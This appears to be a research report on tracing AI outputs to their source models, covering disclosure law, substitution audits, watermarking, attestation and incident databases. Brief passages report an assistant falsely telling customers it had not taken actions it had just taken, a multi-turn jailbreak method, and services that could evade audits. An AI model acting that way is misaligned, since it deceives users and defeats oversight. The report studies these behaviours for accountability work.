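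The result probably depends on how similar the models are. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding test on which six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the same harness, while changing the harness shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) also found that the choice of harness affects safety more in stronger models than in weaker ones. If that holds generally, the sceptics' argument will get stronger as models improve.

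The view that naming the model adds little applies better to comparing products than to investigating one answer. If a clinic's three models have the same instructions and filters, the model may be the main difference between a good answer and a bad one. A firm that knows which model failed can test it against the other two under the same conditions, but only if it kept the instructions.

Someone who knows only the model's name and its answer can easily misread what caused the answer. In experiments on moral dilemmas, Nguyen and colleagues trained a LLaMA model to break norms and found that it gave self-interested reasons in 85% of the answers they checked by hand. The original model also gave such reasons in 85% of answers when a prompt told it to break norms.

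Huyut's results give another reason to record more than the model's name. In 26% of the rule violations, the assistant told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. A reviewer with only the transcript and the correct model name would have recorded these cases as proper refusals. Huyut therefore recommends checking the log of actions and testing each combination of model and harness.

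For agents, the operator may matter much more in law than the model. In Techdirt's *Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law. But You Might.*, Masnick (2026) describes an August ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The court held that, under the federal hacking law, a person accesses a computer and the agent does not. Masnick adds that the difficulty is identifying that person, as it was for the volunteer whom the OpenClaw agent attacked.

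### Trade secrets, attackers and blind tests

A software firm might want to hide its AI supplier because a competitor that knew the name could copy the product more easily. A recent case about a different kind of disclosure suggests that courts will want evidence of such harm. xAI, the maker of Grok, sued over California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued, among other things, that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets.

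In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not described its own precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law* that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries.

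A supplier's name is more specific than a summary of data, so a firm that keeps the name secret could probably describe its secret better than xAI did. The firm would still have to explain why the name is valuable and how it keeps the name secret. A fingerprint test like the one Zhang and colleagues used on resellers sometimes lets any customer identify the model.

The same tests weaken the argument about security. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may fail on another, so knowing the model's name saves an attacker some time, and knowing the exact version probably saves more. But some attacks work without either. Lee and colleagues used a method that rewrites a harmful request in response to the model's earlier replies. It succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the model ran inside the five harnesses. Hiding the name would give a company little protection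 against such an attack.

Blind testing is a better reason for temporary secrecy. Anonymous releases such as Ox Alpha let users judge a model's answers without knowing the brand, and brands seem to influence people. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey, found that 54% of people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. The figure for Gemini was 60%. A public label would spoil a blind test, but the platform running the test can record the developer's name and give it to an investigator if something goes wrong.

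A duty to announce every change of model could also discourage useful changes. OpenAI's users complained when ChatGPT moved some sensitive conversations to another model, and some companies that expect such complaints may leave a less suitable model in place. A notice about the change might also upset a person in distress. A rule that required only a log entry would avoid these problems.

### Privacy and compelled speech

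A provenance record can identify the person who used a model, though the model's name alone does not. Suppose a government critic makes a satirical video with an AI tool that adds a unique identifier to the file. An official could ask the company which account the identifier belongs to, even if the record leaves out the user's name.

The US Supreme Court gave anonymous speakers some protection in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A law requiring people to put their own names on AI-generated political videos would have to overcome that precedent, but one requiring only the model's name would not identify the speaker.

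Companies and users can also object to having to add a label. *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (Henderson, Stanford HAI, 2023) summarises an argument made with the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley that the US First Amendment probably protects much AI output, partly because users have a right to receive it. If the output is protected, a compulsory label may be compelled speech.

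Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody video with an imitated voice, challenged California's AB 2839, which restricted election deepfakes and required labels on satire. Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, reports that the court had temporarily blocked the law and was considering a final ruling, which later went against the state. The judge had noted that the required label would fill the whole screen. A line of metadata naming a model would interfere with a joke far less than that label.

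American courts are more tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. Judge Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech, which gets weaker protection than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (quoted in MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

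Not all free-speech advocates oppose AI transparency laws. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief on California's side, arguing that AI companies control access to information about how their systems work and that transparency laws help users make informed decisions.

Another Ninth Circuit ruling, on a First Amendment challenge to California's climate disclosure laws, may indicate which disclosures a state can require. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state can make companies disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The court temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that a duty to name the model a firm ordered would be easier to defend than a duty to assess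 that model's dangers.

### How people respond to AI labels

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Without a label, the conversation moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label in the EU's design, it moved them by practically the same amount, 13.1 points. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its aim to persuade them and hide that aim, and their views moved by only 6.3 points.

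People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only that label remembered it. It added little to what they knew, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. This also supports the sceptics' first argument, since the useful information was about the chatbot's instructions and purpose.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from 2,610 people who used a chatbot that flattered them. A basic AI label did not significantly change how they saw the chatbot. A warning about the flattery slightly lowered their moral trust in it (by 0.18 standard deviations) but had limited influence on how far they accepted its advice.

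Labels may have a larger effect when readers would otherwise assume a person wrote the text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a nationally representative British survey experiment in which a label made people consider a text less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy it described, but had no significant effect on their support for that policy.

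Labels can also disadvantage people who are honest about using AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI, even when disclosure was compulsory. A company that hides its use of AI avoids this loss of trust unless somebody finds out. When only some items carry a warning, readers tend to find the others more credible, according to research reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Labelling rules with many exemptions could therefore make unlabelled AI text look more reliable than it is.

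None of these experiments compared a model's name with a plain "AI-generated" label, so they don't show that people would ignore the name. The consumer survey shows that people trust some brands more than others, but not whether a name on an answer would change what they do with it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers rated posts altered by Gemma3:4b as slightly less trustworthy than posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that difference could come from the writing itself.

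Even if the clinic's patient would have ignored the model's name when reading the advice, a lawyer might need it a month later. The label studies are good evidence against expecting labels to protect users as they read an output, but they provide little evidence about the value of a record after an injury.

### Telling only a regulator, a court or the victim

Most of the objections are much weaker if the firm has to keep a record and disclose it only after something has gone wrong.

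| Objection | Naming the model to everyone | Confidential disclosure after harm |
|---|---|---|
| The name explains little | Strong when people compare different products | Weak if the investigator also gets the instructions and action logs |
| Trade secrets | Moderate, if the firm can show real harm | Weak, since a court can limit who sees the name |
| Help to attackers | Fairly weak | Very weak |
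| Blind tests and switching | Moderate | None |
| Exposing the user | Strong if the record leads to an account | Still serious, because officials may demand the record |
| Compelled speech | Unsettled in the United States | Weaker, since courts routinely order companies to produce evidence |
| Users ignore labels | Plausible, but untested for model names | Irrelevant |

The privacy objection is the strongest, but its force depends on what the firm has to store. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, suggest that developers could keep a private log of everything their models generate and let people check a text against it. This would avoid labels but create an archive of private conversations, including the patient's questions about symptoms. A log that records only which model answered each request would be much safer.

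Disclosure to victims needs a threshold, because a firm that had to answer anyone claiming an injury would in effect be naming its models publicly. The plausibility test in Article 9 of the EU's Product Liability Directive is a reasonable threshold. A regulator could get the model's name without waiting for a lawsuit. The regulator might then have to decide whether to warn the pharmacy and the insurer that use the same model, and a useful warning would probably have to name the model.

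## Whether the source of an output can be proved afterwards

Confidential disclosure works only if the firm kept a record and tells the truth about it. If the clinic's software firm has no log, or has one that the patient's lawyer does not believe, somebody has to establish the source from other evidence.

An investigator could test which model the chatbot is running now by sending it questions and studying the replies. They could also try to trace one past output, such as the advice the patient received on 9 March 2027, to the model that produced it. Researchers have made much more progress on testing live services than on tracing single outputs, and a good live test does not establish which model produced a past output.

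A live test measures the service on the day of the test, and the firm may have replaced a model since March. The test also uses dozens or hundreds of answers to questions that the tester chose, while the patient has only one answer to a question about symptoms. Most importantly, the result applies to the service as a whole. If a service secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, a good test can detect this but not identify which requests were diverted. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, calls this kind of partial substitution "invisible in any single response".

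### Comparing a service with the real model

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model it claims to run, then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The tester has to compare many answers because a language model chooses its words partly at random and rarely gives the same long answer twice.

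Their measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If P is the trusted model and Q is the service, then:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two of the trusted model's answers to the same prompt, q and q′ are two of the service's answers, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function k scores how similar two answers are. The version that worked best counts the positions where both answers have the same token (a word or part of a word).

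Suppose the trusted model's answers match each other at 20% of positions on average, the service's answers match each other at 22%, and answers from one match answers from the other at 19.5%. The MMD is 0.20 + 0.22 − 2 × 0.195, or 0.03. If both sources were the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be about zero. To judge whether 0.03 is more than chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the MMD is at least 0.03.

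In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected the typical alteration to a model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money. The test was much less likely to detect the mildest quantisation. It always detected a swap for a different model, except between models in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four swaps.

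In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11 as different from Meta's originals, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. This does not show that Perplexity swapped the model, because unusual settings could also have made its answers less varied. All the endpoints from Together AI, Microsoft and Deepinfra passed. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI and disclosed the connection.

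In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) test whether a paid service runs the right model. They ask the service 100 questions once each, and ask their own copy of the model each question 100 times. They score each answer by where its words tend to fall in the model's list of possible next words, ordered from most to least likely. For each question, they then rank the service's answer by score among the 100 local ones. If the service runs the right model, its answer is as likely to come 3rd as 97th, so the ranks should spread evenly over the 100 questions. The questions come from real conversations, which makes it hard for a dishonest service to recognise the audit.

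The test's detection rate was averaged over shares of substituted answers ranging from none to all. The average was above 85% for hidden instructions that switch off a model's safeguards, and between 39% and 64% for models stored at 4-bit precision. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it was about 5%, the same rate at which the test would flag a service that had substituted nothing. The test also needs a local copy of the model, so an outsider cannot use it on Claude or GPT.

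One of their trials shows how an honest company could be accused of fraud. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the MMD test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

### Identifying a model from chosen questions

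An equality test can show that a service differs from the advertised model, but not what the service is running instead. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tries to identify the model from its answers to eight prompts, using a small neural network trained on answers from known models. The prompts include questions about the model's training and requests it should refuse. Asking a model its name is not enough, because models often get it wrong. For example, OpenChat identified itself as ChatGPT, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen named DeepMind as its developer.

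The team simulated applications with varied hidden instructions, randomness settings and retrieved documents, and tested LLMmap on configurations that were not used in training. LLMmap identified the right version out of 42 in 95.3% of cases with all eight questions, and in about 90% with three. It was least accurate on one of Meta's Llama models, which it confused with a fine-tuned descendant of that model.

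This accuracy depends on having the right model on the list. Pasquini and colleagues can add a model without retraining the network by storing a signature of its answers, and accuracy for models added this way was about 81%. If the database has no signature for the model, a separate check has to detect that it is unknown, which it did correctly about 82% of the time. An operator can also reduce accuracy by changing the answers. When the simulated applications replaced refusals and any answer that named a model, accuracy fell by more than half, although asking different questions restored most of it.

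In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test that uses obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows, where it gives the same answer every time and other models often answer differently. The answer can be wrong, since a wrong figure that one model reliably repeats identifies it better than a correct one that every model knows. The test measures how often the official service contradicts its own earlier answers, and flags a reseller that contradicts those same answers significantly more often.

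This method needs access only to the official API, so it works on closed models. Among 16 commercial models, it detected all 155 substitutions with a model from the same or a cheaper price tier, and it raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. Testing a service that claims to sell GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the test questions are ready.

Fang and colleagues also tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were labelled as Claude models. One service advertised as Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from the official service 43.8% of the time, while the official service's own answers differed from each other 1.3% of the time. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.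 That pattern seems unlikely to be accidental, but Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of substitution.

### Honest differences and determined cheats

Two honest companies can run the same model with different instructions, randomness settings and retrieved documents. Fang and colleagues checked how the tests perform under such differences by running five models in six realistic setups. In the 30 trials with the right model, the MMD test wrongly flagged 29 as substitutions and LLMmap wrongly flagged 19. LLMmap also missed 14 of 60 real substitutions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) introduced IRIS, which uses requests for random output and can estimate the share of traffic diverted to another model. IRIS wrongly flagged six trials and missed 12 substitutions.

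KBF made no errors in these trials. Its developers ran the rival tests and chose the setups, which may have favored KBF, but false accusations in 29 of 30 trials are too many for that to explain.

A tester can avoid false accusations by setting a higher threshold, but will then miss more cheating. *API-TAIL* raised the thresholds until a wide range of honest setups would pass. With those thresholds, neither the MMD test nor the rank test detected anything in the main comparison, where the service diverted 10% of 200 requests. So the two papers criticise the MMD test for opposite faults, and both can be right, because the result depends on how much honest variation the tester allows for.

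API-TAIL's own test scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, such as a different randomness setting, and counts the answers that still look odd. At the same 10% rate, it caught the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, and falsely flagged each honest service in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. It never caught an older Qwen release on the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings, but it caught the same release from another host 69% of the time. Like the rank test, it works only for models the tester can download.

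A seller who expects an audit is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a service can recognise standard test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A service could also treat agents differently from people chatting. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ, to an agent's choice of tools, which might make it better at detecting this different treatment.

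Cai and colleagues found that every method based on text alone performed poorly at detecting subtle model substitution. Classifiers used to distinguish 8-bit versions of four models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than chance. On a broad knowledge test, a large Llama model scored 78.2% and its compressed version 77.8%. The MMD test rarely detected compressed versions of small models, even when every answer came from the compressed version. For larger models, its detection rate fell to 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version.

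Log probabilities, which show how likely each word was according to the model, gave a much clearer signal. But the supplier decides whether to release them, and the tester again needs a copy of the model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-based method works reliably against a supplier determined to cheat. KBF has improved on the tests they examined, but its developers concede that it gives no guarantee against a supplier who recognises the test questions.

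A substitution that barely changes the answers may also be unlikely to injure anyone. But an average score can hide a rare dangerous error, and the clinic's patient would be complaining about such an error.

### Hardware attestation and its costs

Cai and colleagues suggest proving the model's identity with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot secretly read or alter. When a supplier loads its software and a model, the hardware hashes both and signs the hashes with a key built into the chip. The customer compares the signed hashes with published ones. If the supplier had loaded a cheaper model, its hash would not match.

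The team measured the cost by running a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protection.

| Measure | One request at a time | 64 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 71 ms instead of 65 (9% longer) | 79 ms instead of 68 (16% longer) |
| Tokens per second | 99 instead of 117 (15% fewer) | 943 instead of 971 (3% fewer) |

The 3% loss probably matters most to a supplier, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token. A large model that runs across many chips might lose more or less. Purely mathematical proofs don't need special chips, but they have been far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which proving one prediction by an image classifier took 41 minutes.

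The greater obstacle is that the supplier has to cooperate. It must buy suitable hardware, publish the hashes and let outsiders inspect the software around the model. Suppliers with something to hide won't volunteer, although a hospital or government could refuse to buy from them. Customers also have to trust the chip maker. With a closed model, they have to trust the supplier as well, because a hash shows that the file hasn't changed but not that it contains the model the supplier claims.

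The attestation must also cover the answers. Otherwise a reseller could show customers one properly attested machine and answer them from another. If the sealed environment signed each answer along with the model's hash, the patient could prove years later which model had written the advice. No test of a live service can prove that. However, somebody would have to set up the signing before the injury and keep the signature.

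### Detecting a watermark in one answer

Watermarking is the main technique for tracing a single text that carries no signature. In the best-known scheme, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, a secret key and the preceding word determine a list of favoured next words. The list changes with every word, and the software makes the model more likely to choose from it. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many of the text's words came from them.

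Suppose the patient's answer has 200 words and each list contains 25% of the vocabulary. Text without the watermark should contain about 50 favoured words. The detector finds 80. To see how unusual this is, it computes a z-score, the distance from the expected number in standard deviations:

z = (found − expected) ÷ √(words × share × (1 − share))

z = (80 − 50) ÷ √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 30 ÷ 6.12 ≈ 4.9

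If each word counts independently, unmarked text would contain 80 or more favoured words about once in 450,000 cases. Short answers give much weaker evidence. At the same rate, a 30-word answer would contain 12 favoured words, for a z-score of 1.9, and unmarked text would reach that count by chance about one time in 20.

A score of 4.9 is strong evidence that someone generated the text with this key. If supplier B uses one key for all its models, the score is evidence that the text came from B, but it doesn't show which version produced it. B could give each version its own key, but the investigator would then have to test every key. With 1,000 keys, the chance of at least one false match at this level rises to about 1 in 450.

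A watermark also does not show when or for whom the text was written. Someone could ask B's model to write dangerous advice and then falsely claim that it came from the clinic's chatbot, and the text would still carry a genuine watermark.

Rewriting a text weakens its watermark. If somebody replaced half of the 200 words, the expected number of favoured words would fall from 80 to about 65, and the z-score would fall to 2.4. Both would usually fall further, because each replaced word also changes the list of favoured words for the next position. Another language model can paraphrase a text this thoroughly in seconds, so the absence of a watermark does not prove that a supplier's system didn't produce the text.

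Forging a watermark is more worrying in court than removing one, because it can make an innocent supplier look responsible. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, warn that attackers may be able to do either, especially once the keys or methods become known. Researchers have also shown that attackers without the key can sometimes learn enough about a service's favoured words, by sending it many requests, to write text that the detector identifies as watermarked. This is easier with some watermarking schemes than others, so a court would need to know which one the supplier used.

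### Whether tracing is possible in principle

Cebrian and colleagues mainly ask whether anyone could identify a model from its text without a watermark or signature. They borrow a framework that Gold introduced in 1967 to study how languages can be learned. An observer sees an endless series of outputs from an unknown model and, after each one, guesses which model it is. Everything the model can write appears at some point in the series. Attribution succeeds if the observer eventually names the right model and never changes the answer.

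| Candidate models | If only the set of possible texts matters | If models also differ in how likely each text is |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | Not possible in general | Not possible in general |
| A known, finite list | Possible | Not always possible |

When there are infinitely many candidates, fine-tuning makes the source hard to identify, because however many texts the observer has seen from a general model, there could be a narrower model that writes only those texts. When the list of candidates is finite, the observer can wait for texts that rule out the wrong ones. But if two models can write exactly the same texts and differ only in how likely they are to write each one, no text can rule out either model.

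The last result depends on the strong assumption that an adversary chooses the order in which the texts appear, so the observer cannot learn anything from how often each one occurs. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that the observer might tell the models apart if the texts came at their natural frequencies. In the live tests, they do. A real investigator has less data than the theory allows but also sees the natural frequencies, which are hidden in the theory, so failure with unlimited data does not imply failure with less, contrary to the team's argument.

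The theory explains why one answer rarely rules out a model. Almost any large model could have written the patient's advice, so an investigator can only ask which was most likely to. With the exact prompt and access to all three models, the investigator could calculate how likely each was to produce those words, though suppliers of closed models would have to provide the probabilities. Suppose B's model was 20 times as likely to do so as either of the others. The probability that B was the source would then rise from 27%, its risk-weighted share calculated earlier, to 88%. The factor of 20 is invented, and closely related models would give a much smaller one.

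Rerunning the request would be a stronger check if the supplier had saved the seed, the number that fixed the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the MMD and rank tests compare distributions and don't use a shared seed. Even a rerun may not reproduce the text word for word. When Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness and gave 100 questions to commercial services and their own copies of the same models, the outputs never matched exactly.

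Cebrian and colleagues also count how many models could be the source of an anonymous text. If C is the number of closed models, O the number of open ones and D the number of public datasets, and each open model can be fine-tuned on at most one dataset, the count is:

N = C + O × (1 + D)

From data on 359 models and 112 datasets, the researchers calculate that there were more than 30,000 candidates by 2025, a number that had been doubling about every six months. Most of these are combinations that may never have been built. By the researchers' own optimistic estimate, a top supercomputer would take 1.3 seconds to check one text of 100,000 tokens against all the known models, and 200 years to check everything Americans generate in a year. For a single lawsuit, computing power is therefore less of an obstacle than getting access to the models and a reliable list of candidates. The clinic's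 patient has these, but the victim of an anonymous post does not.

Tracing can succeed when few tools could have made the output. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary, and analysts studied the audio and traced it to software from ElevenLabs. The company said it could not comment on specific incidents. Cebrian and colleagues take this as a hint that the company could not tell whether its software was responsible, but companies under investigation often decline to comment on things they know.

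### From a test result to legal proof

The probability that a flagged service really substitutes models depends on how common substitution is, as well as on the test's accuracy. Suppose a test detects 95% of substitutions and falsely flags 5% of honest services. If 100 of 1,000 services substitute models, the test flags 95 of them and 45 of the 900 honest services, so 68% of the flagged services are dishonest. If only 20 substitute models, the test flags 19 of them and 49 of the 980 honest services, so 28% of the flagged services are dishonest.

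On these figures alone, a probability of 68% would meet the "more likely than not" standard of American and English civil courts, and 28% would not. A result from this test meets that standard only if the starting probability is above 5%. The clinic case would be heard by a German court, where the judge must be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt, so 68% would probably not be enough without other evidence.

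The lawyers would therefore argue about the starting probability as much as about the test. A starting probability of 10% may be too low for an anonymous reseller that charges less than the official price. Fang and colleagues flagged a quarter of the endpoints in their main field sample, and nearly half of the endpoints in the CISPA audit of shadow APIs failed, although neither sample was random and some of those flags may be wrong. For a well-known company selling its own model, even 2% may be too high.

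Real tests can be much less informative than the one in this example. The table applies the same calculation to the results Fang and colleagues got with different setups.

| Test | Substitutions detected | Honest services flagged | Probability after a flag, starting from 10% | Starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 5% | 68% | 28% |
| KBF | 60 of 60 | 0 of 30 | About 53% or more | About 17% or more |
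| IRIS | 48 of 60 | 6 of 30 | 31% | 8% |
| LLMmap | 46 of 60 | 19 of 30 | 12% | 2% |
| MMD test | 60 of 60 | 29 of 30 | 10% | 2% |

The MMD test detected every substitution, but it also flagged nearly every honest service, so a flag from it is almost no evidence of substitution here. It would perform better if the tester could match the service's settings. The figures for KBF are conservative because, although it raised no false alarms in 30 trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 10%.

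Repeating a test helps only if its errors are independent. Two independent flags from the 95% test would raise the probability from 2% to 88%. But if a missing space at the start of every answer caused a false alarm, it would cause the same one each time, and ten repetitions would only make the mistake look more certain. A second test of a different kind is therefore better evidence than a repeat of the first.

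Showing that a service diverts some requests to another system is enough for a customer who wants a refund for false advertising, but the injured patient must also prove that it diverted their request. If the evidence makes it 68% likely that the service diverts one request in ten, the probability that it diverted the patient's request is only about 7%, unless something in the answer suggests otherwise.

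### Logs, and suppliers under suspicion

A log makes most of this arithmetic unnecessary because it records a particular event. Suppose supplier B's log shows a request from the firm's account at 14:32 on 9 March, with a reply that matches the patient's transcript word for word. Different models may give the same advice, but they would rarely produce the same 200 words independently. The log will therefore usually show which model answered, and a court may order the supplier to disclose it.

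The supplier could store a hash of each reply, rather than the conversation itself, with the time, the account and the model version. An investigator could then hash the replies in the patient's transcript and look for a match. This would fail if the firm's filter had changed even a comma. Very short replies would match many entries, so the investigator would need the time and account to tell them apart.

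If the supplier is the suspect, its log is not independent evidence. A supplier that secretly forwarded questions to a competitor could easily log its own model's name in every entry. An investigator then needs records that the supplier does not control, such as payments to other suppliers, a cloud host's record of what ran on its machines, or the competitor's log.

The allegations against Moonshot show how comparing users' transcripts with a provider's records could identify the source of an answer. Kimi users may still have transcripts of the answers they received, and Anthropic may have stored the replies that Claude sent to the suspicious accounts. If a long reply appeared in both places, that would show that Claude had written it, even though the accounts were in false names. Because Anthropic is an interested party, it should hand its records to a court or regulator before seeing any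 of the users' transcripts.

Suppliers can make their logs more believable by depositing a hash of each day's entries with an outside body. Anyone could then detect later edits, but not entries that were false from the start. Secret test purchases can help cast doubt on false entries. If reliable tests in February and April both indicated that the service was substituting models, a court would have good reason to doubt a March log that named only the advertised model, although the tests could not identify the source of the patient's answer.

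## What incident reports lose when the system is unnamed

A log can show which model advised one patient, but people usually search logs only after they suspect a problem. If the same model has also harmed a pharmacy's customer and an insurer's client, a regulator will probably learn of the connection only through incident reports, if at all.

### Ten harms with one cause

To connect separate reports, an analyst needs each one to give the date, the kind of harm, and the model and version, named the same way across brands. The analyst also needs a rough count of the answers each version gave, since a popular model can attract more reports than an obscure one even if it is safer.

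Suppose 200 brands of health chatbot each give 100,000 answers a month, and one answer in a million normally does harm. If people report every harm, a regulator receives about 20 reports a month. Supplier B then releases version 4.2, which does harm ten times as often, and ten of the brands use it. The regulator now receives about one report a month about each of those ten brands, and about 19 in total about the other 190.

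The table gives the chance of seeing at least that many reports in a month if no version were faulty.

| What the reports name | Reports received | Expected without a fault | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 in total | 20 | 1 in 30 |
| The brand | 1 for each faulty brand | 0.1 | 1 in 10 for each brand |
| The right version, every time | 10 for version 4.2 | 1 | 1 in 9 million |
| The right version, in 30% of reports | 3 for version 4.2 | 0.3 | 1 in 280 |
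| The wrong version, in four of the ten | 6 for version 4.2 | 1 | 1 in 1,700 |
| The same four reports, seen from the other side | 5 for a harmless version | 1 | 1 in 270 |

Brand names hardly help, because about 18 of the 190 other brands will also have at least one report that month by chance. The fault is obvious if every report includes the version, but if only 30% do, a regulator watching 50 versions would see an equally strong false alarm about every six months.

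An incident report that names the wrong system does more damage than one that names none. If four of the ten firms bought through a reseller that misstated the version, their reports leave investigators with less evidence against version 4.2 and misleading evidence against another developer's model. Investigators might spend weeks testing that model and find nothing.

Naming the system cannot make up for harms that nobody reports. If people reported one harm in five, the regulator would have two correctly labelled reports for version 4.2 instead of ten, and that many would appear by chance about one time in 57.

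Even if every system were labelled perfectly, it is unclear whether harm from one model that is spread across many separate deployments should count as one incident or ten. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count such harm among the unsolved questions.

### Missing names in the public databases

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions and editors, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) combines them with a third collection, AIAAIC. It uses data from 1 September 2026 for the AI Incident Database and from 8 September for the other two. Merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents dating back to 2016.

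Of the 9,001 incidents, 3,828 involved malicious use, such as fraud and deepfakes. For 1,706 of the malicious cases, or 45%, the records named neither the provider nor the deployer of the AI system, so at least 19% of all incidents lack both names. Language models did most of the work of classifying the incidents, though one of them agreed closely with a person on a sample of 100.

The share with no named developer must be higher, because a record that named only a deployer still counted as complete. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which reclassifies entries from the AI Incident Database, lists the developer as unknown in almost half of reported incidents, but gives no date for that figure. It also associates OpenAI with more incidents than any other developer, which may reflect ChatGPT's popularity as much as its safety.

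According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), nearly all records in the AI Incident Database have something in the fields for the deployer and the system. When a news story doesn't identify the tool behind a deepfake, editors often enter a placeholder, so counting blank fields would miss most of the records that don't name the system.

In November 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake technology developers* page looked much like a company's profile. It grouped together fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey school, North Koreans who reportedly used AI-generated identities to get remote jobs, and a cookware scam that imitated Taylor Swift. Nothing suggests that the same developer made the tools used in all three.

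Similar cases may also be filed separately, since the AI Incident Database has different pages for *Unnamed deepfake technology developers*, *Unknown AI developers* and *Unknown large language model developer*. One investment fraud appears under three placeholders, including *Generative AI developers*. An analyst who sorted incidents by developer would therefore find meaningless clusters and could miss real ones.

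Adding up the placeholder pages would not give a reliable total either, because some of the incidents on them have a named company. The *Generative AI developers* page includes a dispute over Meta's alleged use of pirated books, with Meta listed by name. The record of the New Jersey case names an app that the pupils allegedly used, but has only the placeholder for its developer.

Some entries in the OECD's monitor are even vaguer. *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (OECD, 2026) summarises experts' warnings about fake calls, emails and videos without naming any developer or system. It may help readers follow the growth of fraud, but they cannot use it to trace the tools involved.

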